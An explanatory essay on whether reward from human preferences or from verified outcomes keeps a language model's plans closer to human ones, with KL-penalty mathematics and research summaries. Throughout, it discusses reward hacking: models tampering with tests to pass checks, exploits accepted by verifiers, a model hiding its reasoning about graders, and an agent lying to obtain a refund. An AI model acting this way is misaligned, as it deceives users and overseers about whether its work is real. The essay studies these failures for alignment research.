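# Does reward from human preferences keep an AI's plans more human-like than reward for verified outcomes?

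## The two kinds of reward and three meanings of "human-like"

Developers build a large language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant. Much of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, the output receives a score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

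Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a preference reward, which measures how much people like an output. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an outcome reward, which comes from an automatic check that the result is right. The question is which reward leaves a model's plans closer to the plans people would make. A "plan" here is the course of action a model settles on, whether it writes the plan out or only shows it in its actions.

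### What a base model learns

A base model has been through only pretraining, so it produces whatever would probably come next if a person had written the text. Lambert (2026) gives examples in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continues with George W. Bush, then mentions the governor of Florida and John McCain, followed by an executive order and a convention on plant varieties. Given a question about the capital of France, a base model might continue with the same question about Germany and Italy, since lists of questions are common on web pages.

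This is also why its plans start out resembling human ones. Written text is full of plans, such as recipes, itineraries, and forum posts about how someone fixed a boiler. A model that predicts such text well has to give high probability to the steps people usually take, including their mistakes, in roughly the order they take them. The resemblance is limited because people write down only some of what they do, probably not a typical sample, and because the text is no longer all written by humans. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists synthetic data from other models among the training material.

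Before reinforcement learning, a model usually goes through a short intermediate stage called instruction tuning, in which it practises next-token prediction on examples of questions with good answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for RLHF, used roughly 10,000 examples, mostly written by people. In 2024 the Allen Institute for AI used about a million for its open model Tülu 3, most of them written by other language models. A model's output may therefore already differ somewhat from human text when reinforcement learning begins.

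### Reward from human preferences

The preference pipeline starts with a model writing two responses to the same prompt and a person picking the better one. InstructGPT's developers used 33,000 prompts for this step. The rater chooses between finished responses and does not have to show what they would have done instead.

The next step converts these choices into scores. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every response has a hidden score $r$ and that the chance of a person preferring response $i$ to response $j$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

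$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises a response's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Adding 100 to every score leaves these chances unchanged, so a score measures only how a response compares with others, not whether it is good in absolute terms.

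Developers then train a reward model to produce such scores. They take a language model, attach a small layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the model to reduce $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function on the right of the formula above. This quantity is small when the response the rater chose scores well above the one the rater rejected. Once trained, the reward model can score any text without a human rater.

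Last comes the reinforcement learning itself. The language model writes responses to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts probability towards the high scorers. The reward model is only a stand-in for the raters, though, and hard optimisation tends to turn up responses that score well without being what people wanted (an instance of reward hacking). The usual guard is a KL penalty, a cost that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference model:

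$$\text{maximise} \quad \mathbb{E}[r] \;-\; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The penalty is large when the new model puts substantial probability on outputs to which the reference model gives very little. The larger $\beta$ is, the closer the model stays to its starting point, even when moving away would earn more reward.

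This penalty is only partly a human influence in RLHF. According to Lambert, the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model, so the penalty keeps a model close to human text only as far as the instruction-tuned model is close to it. The penalty also works with any reward. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), a report on an agent for long research tasks, subtracts the same term from what it calls an outcome-based reward. So if an RLHF model stays close to human behaviour, the cause may be the raters or the penalty.

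### Reward for verified outcomes

The outcome pipeline replaces the reward model with a check. The chapter on reasoning models in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* summarizes the training as a loop that samples several answers to each question, adjusts the model towards the correct ones, and repeats with the same questions. One of its examples asks for the sum of all primes below 20. The model can work through the problem in any way, and it puts its final answer in a box. A short program extracts the number and returns 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. For programming, the check is a set of tests. For example, the model is rewarded for a Fibonacci function if the function returns the right values for the inputs 0, 1 and 10.

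GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this kind of training, compares each attempt with other attempts at the same question. Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass. The average reward is 0.25, and after rescaling by the spread, each passing attempt gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. The weight applies to the whole attempt, making passing attempts more likely and failing ones less likely. An attempt that reached 77 by a bizarre route therefore gets the same credit as one that listed the primes and added them up. Developers may make hundreds or thousands of passes over the data, compared with one or two in instruction tuning, so a habit that was rare in the starting model can become routine.

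The best-known early case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained it by applying rule-based rewards for accuracy and format directly to a base model. It did not use a neural reward model because it had found that such models may suffer from reward hacking in large-scale training. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how past research projects unfolded, draws on DeepSeek's January 2025 report.

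People still choose the problems and write many of the tests in this pipeline, and the starting model learned from human-written text. But the pipeline no longer uses anyone's opinion of the response.

The two methods have nearly the same training objective. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) shows that the main difference is the source of the score. RLHF uses a number from a reward model, while RLVR gives a 1 if the answer matches the known one and a 0 if it doesn't. In practice, RLVR models also usually write a reasoning trace, a text the model produces for itself before it answers, while classic RLHF models answer straight away. Reasoning can be combined with preference reward too. Bhaskar and colleagues trained small models to reason first and then scored their answers with a preference reward model. These models beat matched RLHF models without reasoning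 by three to seven points on chat benchmarks scored by LLM judges, which are language models standing in for human raters. Comparing an ordinary chat model with a reasoning model therefore changes both the reward and whether the model reasons before answering.

### One dinner plan, three scores

"Human-like" can mean at least three things, and an ordinary request is enough to show the difference. Suppose a parent of two asks a model to plan a week of family dinners for under $90. The model replies with seven dishes the family has never cooked, a shopping list in the order of the supermarket aisles, and a plan for leftovers that puts half of Monday's cabbage into Thursday's dumplings.

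A plan is *human-typical* if a person in the same situation would be likely to produce it. This one isn't, because most parents would write down four dishes they already know, leave a night for leftovers and order pizza on Friday.

The plan is probably *human-approved*, meaning that people who see it rate it well. A rater with a minute to spend will notice the variety, the budget and the tidy list. But the rater doesn't have to cook the meals, and so may overlook how much work it is to make dumplings on a Thursday evening.

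A plan is *human-readable* if a person can follow and check it, and this one partly qualifies. Every line is in plain English, but the total stays under $90 only if eleven half-used ingredients all stretch as far as planned, and checking that would take most of an hour.

The parent's own list, by contrast, would be entirely typical, unimpressive to a rater, and easy to check at a glance. A program that counts the dinners and adds up the prices could pass both.

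The argument for preference reward is that raters use ordinary human judgment when they score plans, so a plan that seems strange or unacceptable to people scores lower even if it would work. An outcome reward gives the same score to every plan that passes the check, so it doesn't limit the model to plans a person would follow.

The counter-claim is that a preference reward reinforces plans that look good to a rater, and the plan that looks best may be one that no person would make. Training for approval can then make plans less like the ones people usually make, just as training for results can, and may favour plans whose flaws are hard to spot.

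Much of the dispute depends on whether approval is a good proxy for typicality. It is a poor proxy in the dinner example, but how often real training resembles that example is an empirical question.

### Mixed rewards in current models

Leading developers can use both kinds of reward, and the documented recipes do. The final training stage of DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, combined automatic checks with preference reward models, and Lambert writes that reasoning models still use large amounts of RLHF. Anthropic reports that crowd workers help improve its models through preference selection, and in the same document it examines how the model reasons about its grader during training in coding environments.

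The two kinds of reward have also become harder to tell apart, mainly because of rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a response. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how an LLM judge assesses each criterion and the training code combines the results into one number. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. One criterion is that the response contains exactly five, which a simple program could probably verify. Another is that it conveys intrigue and mystery, which is a matter of taste. The rubric labels both as hard rules. Language models often write the rubrics as well as apply them, so the human contribution can be quite indirect.

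*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training that used rule-based checks and test cases where a task was easy to verify. For everything else, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model with rubrics and a generative reward model, a language model that reasons before giving a score. The model being trained also serves as this reward model, and DeepSeek says it needed only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". The released model then learned by imitating more than ten specialist models trained in this way, so neither kind of reward acted on it directly in that last step. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also finds rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, though it notes that developers often document the practice only in part. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a review, describes work in which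 combining checks for closed problems with rubrics for open ones performed better than either signal alone.

LLM judges now supply some outcome rewards as well. The "outcome-based" reward in *Marco DeepResearch* comes from two language models, one that grades every sample and a stronger one that takes the uncertain cases. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) shows that LLM judges are useful even in mathematics, because rule-based checkers often fail to recognise a correct answer when it is a matrix or a piecewise function written in an unexpected form. In 168 cases where a standard checker disagreed with OpenAI's model o3, human labels showed that o3 was right 94% of the time.

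Cost is another reason to use language models' judgments in place of people's. Lambert puts a single human preference judgment at a dollar or more and one from a language model at less than a cent. The same book gives a rule of thumb that human judgments are noisy but have little bias, while those of language models are consistent but biased. A rubric does not solve the problem of using a stand-in for human judgment, either. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. The effect that a 2026 paper reports for a "preference reward" may therefore depend on whether the preferences came from people or language models.

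### Why plans are harder to measure than outputs

Neither standard objective scores the plan. In the formulas Bhaskar and colleagues give, the reward depends only on the final response, even when the model writes a long reasoning trace first. DeepSeek tried scoring the intermediate steps of its reasoning models, and *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* gives three reasons why it stopped: steps are hard to define in general reasoning, their correctness is hard to judge, and scoring them with a learned model invites reward hacking.

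A plan is awkward to grade even when it is the final response. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trains agents to plan trips. A separate language model has to convert each written itinerary into structured data before automatic checks of common sense and hard constraints can run, and a conversion mistake can make the score wrong. Even a perfect score would show only that the trip satisfies the constraints. To measure whether anyone would travel that way, a researcher needs a record of what people did in the same situation. Such records are plentiful for chess moves but much scarcer for household budgets or research projects.

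A model's reasoning trace can leave out part of what drives its plan. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 does not always put its reasoning about being graded into words, and that its reasoning text is denser, more full of jargon and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. Most experiments look instead at something easier to compare, such as a program, a story or a move in a game.

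## What each reward does to a model that imitates people: the mathematics

Each reward changes how often a model produces a given plan, and for an idealised model a short formula gives the change exactly. Take the standard objective, reward minus a KL penalty, and let the reference model be a base model that imitates people. Write $\pi_0(x)$ for the probability that this base model gives to an output $x$. The model that does best on the objective has the probabilities

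$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

As before, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ideal training therefore multiplies the probability that a person would write each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward, then divides by $Z$.

### Where the formula comes from

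The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives $r(x) = \beta \log(\pi^*(x)/\pi_0(x)) + \beta \log Z$. Putting this in place of the reward in the objective makes the $\pi_0$ terms cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every model. The second subtracts a KL divergence, which is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum.

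*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats training with a KL penalty as updating on evidence. The base model provides the initial expectation about what a person would write, and the reward provides the evidence. An ideal outcome-trained model then approximates what a person would write given that the result passes a check, while an ideal preference-trained model approximates what a person would write given that raters like it.

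Dividing the formula for one output $a$ by the formula for another output $b$ removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_0(a)}{\pi_0(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

Most of the theoretical difference between the two rewards follows from this ratio. Any two outputs that pass a pass/fail check get the same reward, so the exponential equals 1 and their relative odds stay the same as in the base model. A graded preference reward rarely gives two outputs the same score, and any difference changes their relative odds.

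### A worked example

Suppose a program fails a test and a model has to fix it. The model can make a small correct patch, rewrite the function correctly, tamper with the test so it always passes, or write a plausible but wrong patch. The table gives invented base probabilities and rater scores, and the results of the formula with $\beta = 0.5$.

| Plan | Base model | Passes the check | Rater score | After outcome reward | After preference reward |
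|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small correct patch | 0.30 | yes | 1 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Correct rewrite | 0.15 | yes | 0 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Tampering with the test | 0.05 | yes | −2 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Plausible wrong patch | 0.50 | no | 1.5 | 0.12 | 0.81 |

For the outcome reward, each passing plan's probability is multiplied by $e^{1/0.5} \approx 7.39$, and the wrong patch stays at 0.50. The results are 2.22, 1.11, 0.37 and 0.50. Dividing each by their total of 4.19 gives the column in the table. The small patch is still twice as likely as the rewrite and six times as likely as tampering. For the preference reward, the four factors are 7.39, 1, 0.018 and 20.1.

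Training makes the wrong patch the most likely one even though raters only slightly prefer it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward lead of 0.5 means that a rater picks the wrong patch over the small correct one in 62% of comparisons. After training, the odds of the wrong patch are about 4.5 to 1, and with $\beta = 0.1$ its probability would be 99.6%.

It isn't obvious which trained model is more human-like. The outcome reward shifted 38% of the probability from one plan to another, and the preference reward shifted 31%. The preference-trained model is slightly closer to the base model because the most common human plan in this example is a mistake. The preference-trained model also fails to fix the bug four times out of five.

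The result depends heavily on what the raters notice. If they ran the code and scored the wrong patch −1, training on the preference reward would give the small correct patch a probability of 91%, the rewrite 6%, the wrong patch 3% and tampering almost nothing. That is better than the result under the outcome reward, because the check gives tampering the same score as a repair.

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the outcome-trained model's probabilities approach 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 and 0. This is the base model conditioned on passing, the distribution you would get by sampling from the base model and discarding every failure. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that, of all the models that always pass, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. The preference-trained model instead approaches a probability of 1 on the wrong patch, because in general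 a graded reward puts all the probability on the top-rated plan in this limit.

So in theory a pass/fail check preserves more of the variety in human plans than a human rating does, because it gives every plan that passes the same reward. Human raters would also preserve the odds among approved plans if they could only approve or reject, with a reward of 1 or 0. A check that rewarded plans by the fraction of tests passed would favour whichever plan passed the most.

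### Conditioning on success

Keeping the base model's odds among passing outputs is only a weak guarantee of human-like plans. A plan is usually an approach that works some of the time, and conditioning on success weights each approach by its success rate. Suppose 90% of programmers guess at a fix, which works 1% of the time, while 10% first write a small program that reproduces the bug, which leads to a fix half the time. Among successes, the second approach accounts for 0.05 out of 0.059, or 85%. The trained model therefore usually takes an approach that is human but that only a minority of programmers use.

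On a harder task, conditioning on passing can turn a rare exploit into the model's usual output. Suppose a base model has a 0.001 probability of finding a passing plan of the kind a person would use, has a 0.004 probability of finding an exploit that wrongly passes the check, and otherwise fails. Conditioned on passing, 80% of its outputs are exploits, up from 0.4%, although exploits are still four times as likely as the human-like passing plans, just as they were in the base model.

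The KL divergence measures how far such a model has moved from the base model. Dymetman shows that conditioning on success gives a divergence of $-\log A$, where $A$ is the base model's chance of passing. If the base model passes half the time, the divergence is 0.69 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Here it is 5.3 nats. Outcome training therefore needs to change a model very little on easy tasks, and the pressure to move away from typical human behaviour is greatest on tasks that people usually fail.

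A preference reward can shift the odds from the exploit towards the honest solution, which a pass/fail check cannot do at any value of $\beta$. If raters recognise the exploit and score it −2, and score the honest solution 1, then with $\beta = 0.5$ the odds in favour of the honest solution rise by a factor of $e^6$, or about 400, from 4 to 1 against to about 100 to 1 in favour. The weakness is that the other 99.5% of the base model's outputs are failures, and how raters score those will largely determine what the model does.

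### Weak penalties and collapse

The formula assumes a fixed reference model, a penalty that stays in force, and training that reaches the optimum. Developers often depart from all of these assumptions. Dymetman notes that some outcome-reward recipes drop the KL penalty because their designers consider it too conservative for long reasoning traces. Without the penalty, every model that always passes is equally good under the objective. In the bug example, a model that always writes the small patch, a model that always tampers with the test, and any mixture of the two all score a perfect 1, so the objective does not favour the human proportions.

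Without the penalty, a model trained to maximise a preference reward would end up producing only the top-rated output. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because putting any probability on the second-best output lowers the expected reward.

Other methods keep the penalty but change the reference model. ProRL, a 2025 method for prolonged training on outcome rewards, periodically replaces the reference model with the current one. If each round reached its optimum, $n$ rounds would give $\pi_0(x)\,e^{n r(x)/\beta}$ up to scaling, which is the same as dividing $\beta$ by $n$. The penalty would still slow training, but it would no longer hold the model near its starting point. Stopping training early may do about as much as a penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which examines how to safely use models that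 predict text, describes evidence that, at a given KL distance, an explicit penalty increases the measured reward but not what the reward is meant to measure.

When many models tie for the best reward, the learning process decides between them, and it tends to favour whatever is already common. Consider the simplest possible model, with one adjustable number per plan, and improve its expected pass/fail reward in small steps in the steepest direction. If $p$ is the current chance of passing, the log-odds between two passing plans $a$ and $b$ change at the rate

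$$\big(\pi(a)-\pi(b)\big)\,(1-p)$$

The small patch starts at 0.30 and the rewrite at 0.15, so the small patch's lead grows from the first step, and it grows faster as the gap widens, until nearly every output passes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this kind of collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, with the KL penalty only counteracting it. Its remedy is to divide the reward for an outcome by how often the model already produces that outcome.

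A KL penalty doesn't always prevent collapse either. Dymetman shows this with strings of three symbols from an alphabet of three. A string passes if its first and last symbols match, as 9 of the 27 strings do, and the base model passes about 35% of the time. The trained model generates each symbol from only the previous one, so it can carry the first symbol to the end only by repeating it. At $\beta = 0.2$, the three strings that repeat one symbol made up 97% of its output. At $\beta = 0.1$, a single string did. The exact formula would have given about 49% to the six passing strings that the model had almost stopped producing.

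Large language models have far fewer restrictions than this toy model, but Dymetman argues that the same thing happens to them because it is easy to learn to produce one passing output and hard to spread probability over all passing outputs in the right proportions. With a small $\beta$, any gain in the pass rate outweighs a loss of variety. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

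*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model can lose its variety by reaching the optimum. Common settings give the KL penalty a very small weight, $\beta$. When $\beta$ is 0.001, a score difference of 0.01 between two outputs multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so a graded reward leaves effectively one solution. When two outputs earn equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the base model. A passing output that starts out a thousand times rarer than another stays a thousand times rarer, however small $\beta$ is.

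GX-Chen and colleagues treat that second effect as a defect, and they raise the reward for rare good outputs until all good outputs are equally likely. For human-likeness, the effect is more of an advantage, because the unequal probabilities come from what people tend to do. Correcting it can therefore make a model more diverse but less human-like. In the bug example, the correction would give each of the three passing plans a probability of one third, raising tampering from 10% of successes to 33%.

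### Errors in the check and errors in the ratings

Tampering survives in the example because the check accepts it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) calls such accepted errors hacks and studies when they become a larger share of the outputs that pass. It analyses training without a KL penalty and finds two effects that contribute to this. Training reinforces hacks in proportion to how common they already are. Also, a change that makes correct answers more likely relative to rejected ones may raise the likelihood of hacks even more, if the model's internal workings link hacks to correct answers.

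In the simplest case, with one adjustable number each for a correct plan, a hack and a failure, their condition reduces to whether hacks already make up more than half of the plans that pass. In the hard task above, hacks make up 80% of passing plans, so training without a penalty would push their share above the 80% that the formula gives. The correct plan would also become more common at first, as failures became rarer, and then become less common while the reward kept rising. In the bug example, hacks start as a tenth of passing plans, and the same idealised training would reduce their share.

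We can't tell from the training record which of these is happening. Moya and colleagues prove that the record would look the same whether every accepted answer was right or some were hacks, because the check returns the same labels either way. No monitor that uses only this record can do better than chance, and a KL penalty cannot guarantee fewer hacks without also losing correct answers. They get around the problem by auditing a sample of accepted answers to find out whether they are correct. In their language-model experiment, reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on audits reversed the trend.

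A preference reward has a different vulnerability, because its errors can be of any size. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as true quality plus an error. Whether a KL penalty controls the error then depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. If they do so at least exponentially fast (light tails), and errors are independent of quality, relaxing the penalty improves true quality.

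If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an enormous reward while staying very close to the base model. In the proof, the model gives outputs scoring above a very high threshold $t$ a total probability of $c/t$, where $c$ is a constant. This raises the average reward by about $c$ or more, because each of these rare outputs scores above $t$. But as $t$ grows, the KL divergence from the base model shrinks towards zero. The resulting model is no more useful than the base model, and behaves differently only in occasional outputs that the reward model wildly overrates. A pass/fail reward avoids this particular failure because no output can score above 1.

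Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones. They scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 outputs from a chat model, and searched for strings with unusually high scores. If the chat model had given the best string they found in 1% of its outputs, its KL divergence from the original model would have been about 13 nats, and its average reward would have risen by less than 0.03. However, both reward models were small, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings.

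Light-tailed errors don't make a preference reward safe, since real errors probably aren't independent of quality. Lambert describes an experiment that split a preference dataset in half and trained a reward model on each half. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the reward model used for training stopped carrying over to the other one. Kwa and colleagues suggest that outputs chosen for large errors also tend to have features that people dislike. Whether the errors tend to make the model's work look better than it is depends more on the raters than on KL divergence.

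### Why staying close to an imitator may not keep a model human-like

All of this uses the base model as a stand-in for people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that this substitution fails in unfamiliar situations, whatever the reward. Their first point is that KL divergence depends on which distribution is measured against which. Pretraining makes the divergence of people from the base model small, so the base model rarely rules out something people do. A KL penalty limits the divergence of the trained model from the base model, but even with pretraining, this doesn't limit the trained model's divergence from people. Suppose people never take a certain action, and the base model, trained on finite data, gives it a 1% chance. A trained model that copies the base model exactly then has infinite divergence from people, even though its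 divergence from the base model is zero.

The main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter ones more weight. For each explanation of how people act, there is a slightly longer one under which they act the same way until some unprecedented event and then do whatever maximises the reward. Past data can't distinguish the two, because the event has never happened. The predictor must therefore give the longer explanation some weight, depending on how many extra bits it takes to describe. A trained model can wait for the event and then switch to getting near-maximal reward, with a KL divergence from the predictor of roughly those extra bits. More training data helps only as the events that are simple to describe occur in it and stop being unprecedented, which happens extraordinarily slowly.

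Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The model in training played a teacher, the base model played a student, and the reward was how positive a sentiment classifier rated the student's replies. Instead of penalizing the teacher's KL divergence from the base model, they capped it at 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation. With the 20-nat cap, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and each empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. The first few silences used most of the 20 nats, but after that the base model also predicted silence, so continuing added almost no divergence.

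A budget of 10 nats is enough to train a model to always do something that the base model does once in 22,000 tries. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence, so the trained teacher probably differed more from real people than from the base model. GPT-3.5-turbo, standing in for human raters, judged the base model's teacher better than the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

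The experiment shows that a very unhuman policy can stay within a modest KL distance if it is simple and most of that distance builds up at the start. But the experiment measured chat behaviour in only a handful of runs, used neither human ratings nor a correctness check, and didn't test the whole theorem, which concerns a predictor that nobody can build. Cohen and colleagues would replace the imitator with one that asks for help when its explanations of human behaviour disagree, but they know of no practical way to build it. Another way to pull a model towards human behaviour is to reward work that is hard to tell from a person's, which *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) found generally more effective than the KL penalty.

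### Whether outcome training leaves the base model's range

If outcome training only reweights what was already there, a trained model should solve no problem that its starting model couldn't solve with enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in $k$ tries. Dymetman cites several papers, including Yue and colleagues' *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), which found that outcome training raises accuracy on a single try but can lower pass@k when $k$ is large, sometimes to below the base model's score. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) also describes this result as frequent. *ProRL* argues that longer training expands what a model can solve, at least in areas where its starting model was weak.

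*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ProRL and other outcome-trained models with their starting models, allowing up to 16,384 attempts at each question. Out of about 3,400 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that its starting model could solve. The two models with 14 billion parameters also lost more questions than they gained, though by a smaller margin. One lost 23 and gained 8, and the other lost 23 and gained 16. Most of the benefit of training was greater reliability on questions the starting models could already solve. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL was right 96% of the time on the first try and its starting model 12%, but both reached 100% with 2,048 tries. On three other puzzle tasks, ProRL still led at the largest number of attempts tested.

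The losses are evidence that real training doesn't follow the formula exactly. Wu and colleagues prove that exact reweighting can't lower pass@k for any $k$, because it multiplies the probability of every correct answer to a question by the same factor, which is at least 1. A model that loses solutions must have changed in some other way, probably by collapsing onto a few favoured answers. In a separate comparison that used the same starting model and dataset for both methods, imitation training maintained or raised the number of solvable questions on all six mathematics benchmarks, while outcome training lowered it on four.

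The gains are easier to reconcile with reweighting. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so no output is strictly outside its range. A model that fails all 8,192 attempts could still have a success rate of up to 0.037%, which training could then have raised. With that many attempts, lucky guesses can also count as solutions, which would make the starting models look more capable than they are.

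These tests provide little evidence about whether plans stayed human-like, because they count correct answers and would not detect a model solving the same question by a completely different method. ProRL also started from a model that DeepSeek had already trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning, rather than from a base model. The largest models in the question-by-question comparison have 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds in much larger models with longer training. A model can also stay within its base model's range and still behave in very unhuman ways, since an exploit with a base probability of 0.004 is well inside that range.

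## The arguments for and against human raters as an anchor

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to get a refund for a cancelled flight. An automatic check that the money arrived would give the same reward to an agent that quoted the airline's refund policy and to one that invented a death in the family. A person who read both agents' emails would almost certainly give the one that lied a lower score.

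The main argument for raters is that they can object to the way a plan works even when it succeeds, and nobody has to foresee the objection. Ajeya Cotra, who studies risks from advanced AI, gives examples in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), an essay about training one model on human feedback across many kinds of task. A model learning to play games might get a chance to cheat unnoticed, and raters could score winning by cheating far below losing honestly. They could also penalise profitable but illegal business advice.

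A developer could add a rule against false claims to the airline check. But the next agent might threaten the clerk or file the same claim forty times, and the developer would have to anticipate each tactic. Raters already know that such tactics are unacceptable.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, makes a related case in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people evaluate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and then train it on those evaluations. Writing down formally what people want looks much harder to him. He accepts that evaluating consequences is hard too, and that simple versions of the approach may be unworkable.

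Raters lose their advantage over a check when they can't see how the AI got its result. In the standard pipeline they compare final responses, and a rater who reads only "Your refund has been approved" doesn't know about the invented funeral. Cotra also expects raters to sometimes defer to automatic measures, such as using a game's score as the reward. The more raters judge by results alone, the more a preference reward becomes an outcome reward assigned by a person.

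### Reinforcement learning and ruthlessness

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has a broader reason to distrust outcome rewards. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) (2026), Byrnes argues that impressive feats don't happen by chance, so an AI that could found a company and run it for years must have some way of finding the rare actions that work. Byrnes sees only two ways to do this in practice. The AI can imitate people who know what to do, or it can search for actions that bring about the results it wants, as reinforcement learning trains it to do.

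A system that imitates people picks up their restraint along with their skills, but one that searches for whatever raises a score has no restraint unless programmers add it. Byrnes argues that nobody yet knows how to do that. As evidence, he cites the experience of researchers who built reinforcement learning agents before language models became dominant, and who found that these agents were ruthless by default when they worked at all.

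Today's language models combine the two. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), an earlier essay by Byrnes, attributes their competent behaviour largely to imitation. On this view, a model gets some niceness from human text and outcome training dilutes it, though Byrnes doesn't claim to know how fast.

The discussion of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* includes a thought experiment about an extreme case of dilution, in which millions of language models are sealed in a box for thousands of years and have developed new sciences by the time it is opened. Something in the box must have decided which new ideas to keep. Byrnes argues that keeping "whatever seems right" would let errors pile up, so the selection would have to depend on what works. Over the centuries, less and less of the models' behaviour would come from the human text they started with.

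Byrnes has several reasons for thinking that imitation still dominates:

- Pretraining gives a model feedback on every token, while a pass/fail check gives at most one bit for an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens. Byrnes estimates that outcome training could use half of all training compute and still supply only about 0.01% of the information.
- Models without outcome training can often solve the same problems if they get enough attempts, as Yue and colleagues found.
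- Companies still pay for more text to imitate, including experts' written reasoning.
- Reasoning traces remain mostly readable, although an outcome reward gives a model no reason to keep them so.

Byrnes also offers an illustrative calculation. Suppose random text would complete a task with probability $10^{-100}$, a base model completes it 0.1% of the time, and outcome training raises that to 90%. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, imitation contributes about 322 bits and outcome training about 10.

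However, the number of bits a model learns from training is a poor measure of how much that training affects its plans. Most of what a model learns in pretraining is facts like which river runs through which town, which have no bearing on whether it cheats. A disposition to cheat might take very few bits. Byrnes grants that even a comparatively small amount of outcome training has caused obvious problems, and takes this as a bad sign for models that get more of it. If so, the 0.01% estimate is not very reassuring, because a tiny share of the information can change a model's conduct a lot. The experiments with repeated attempts also used open models that are now old, and Byrnes warns against relying on them.

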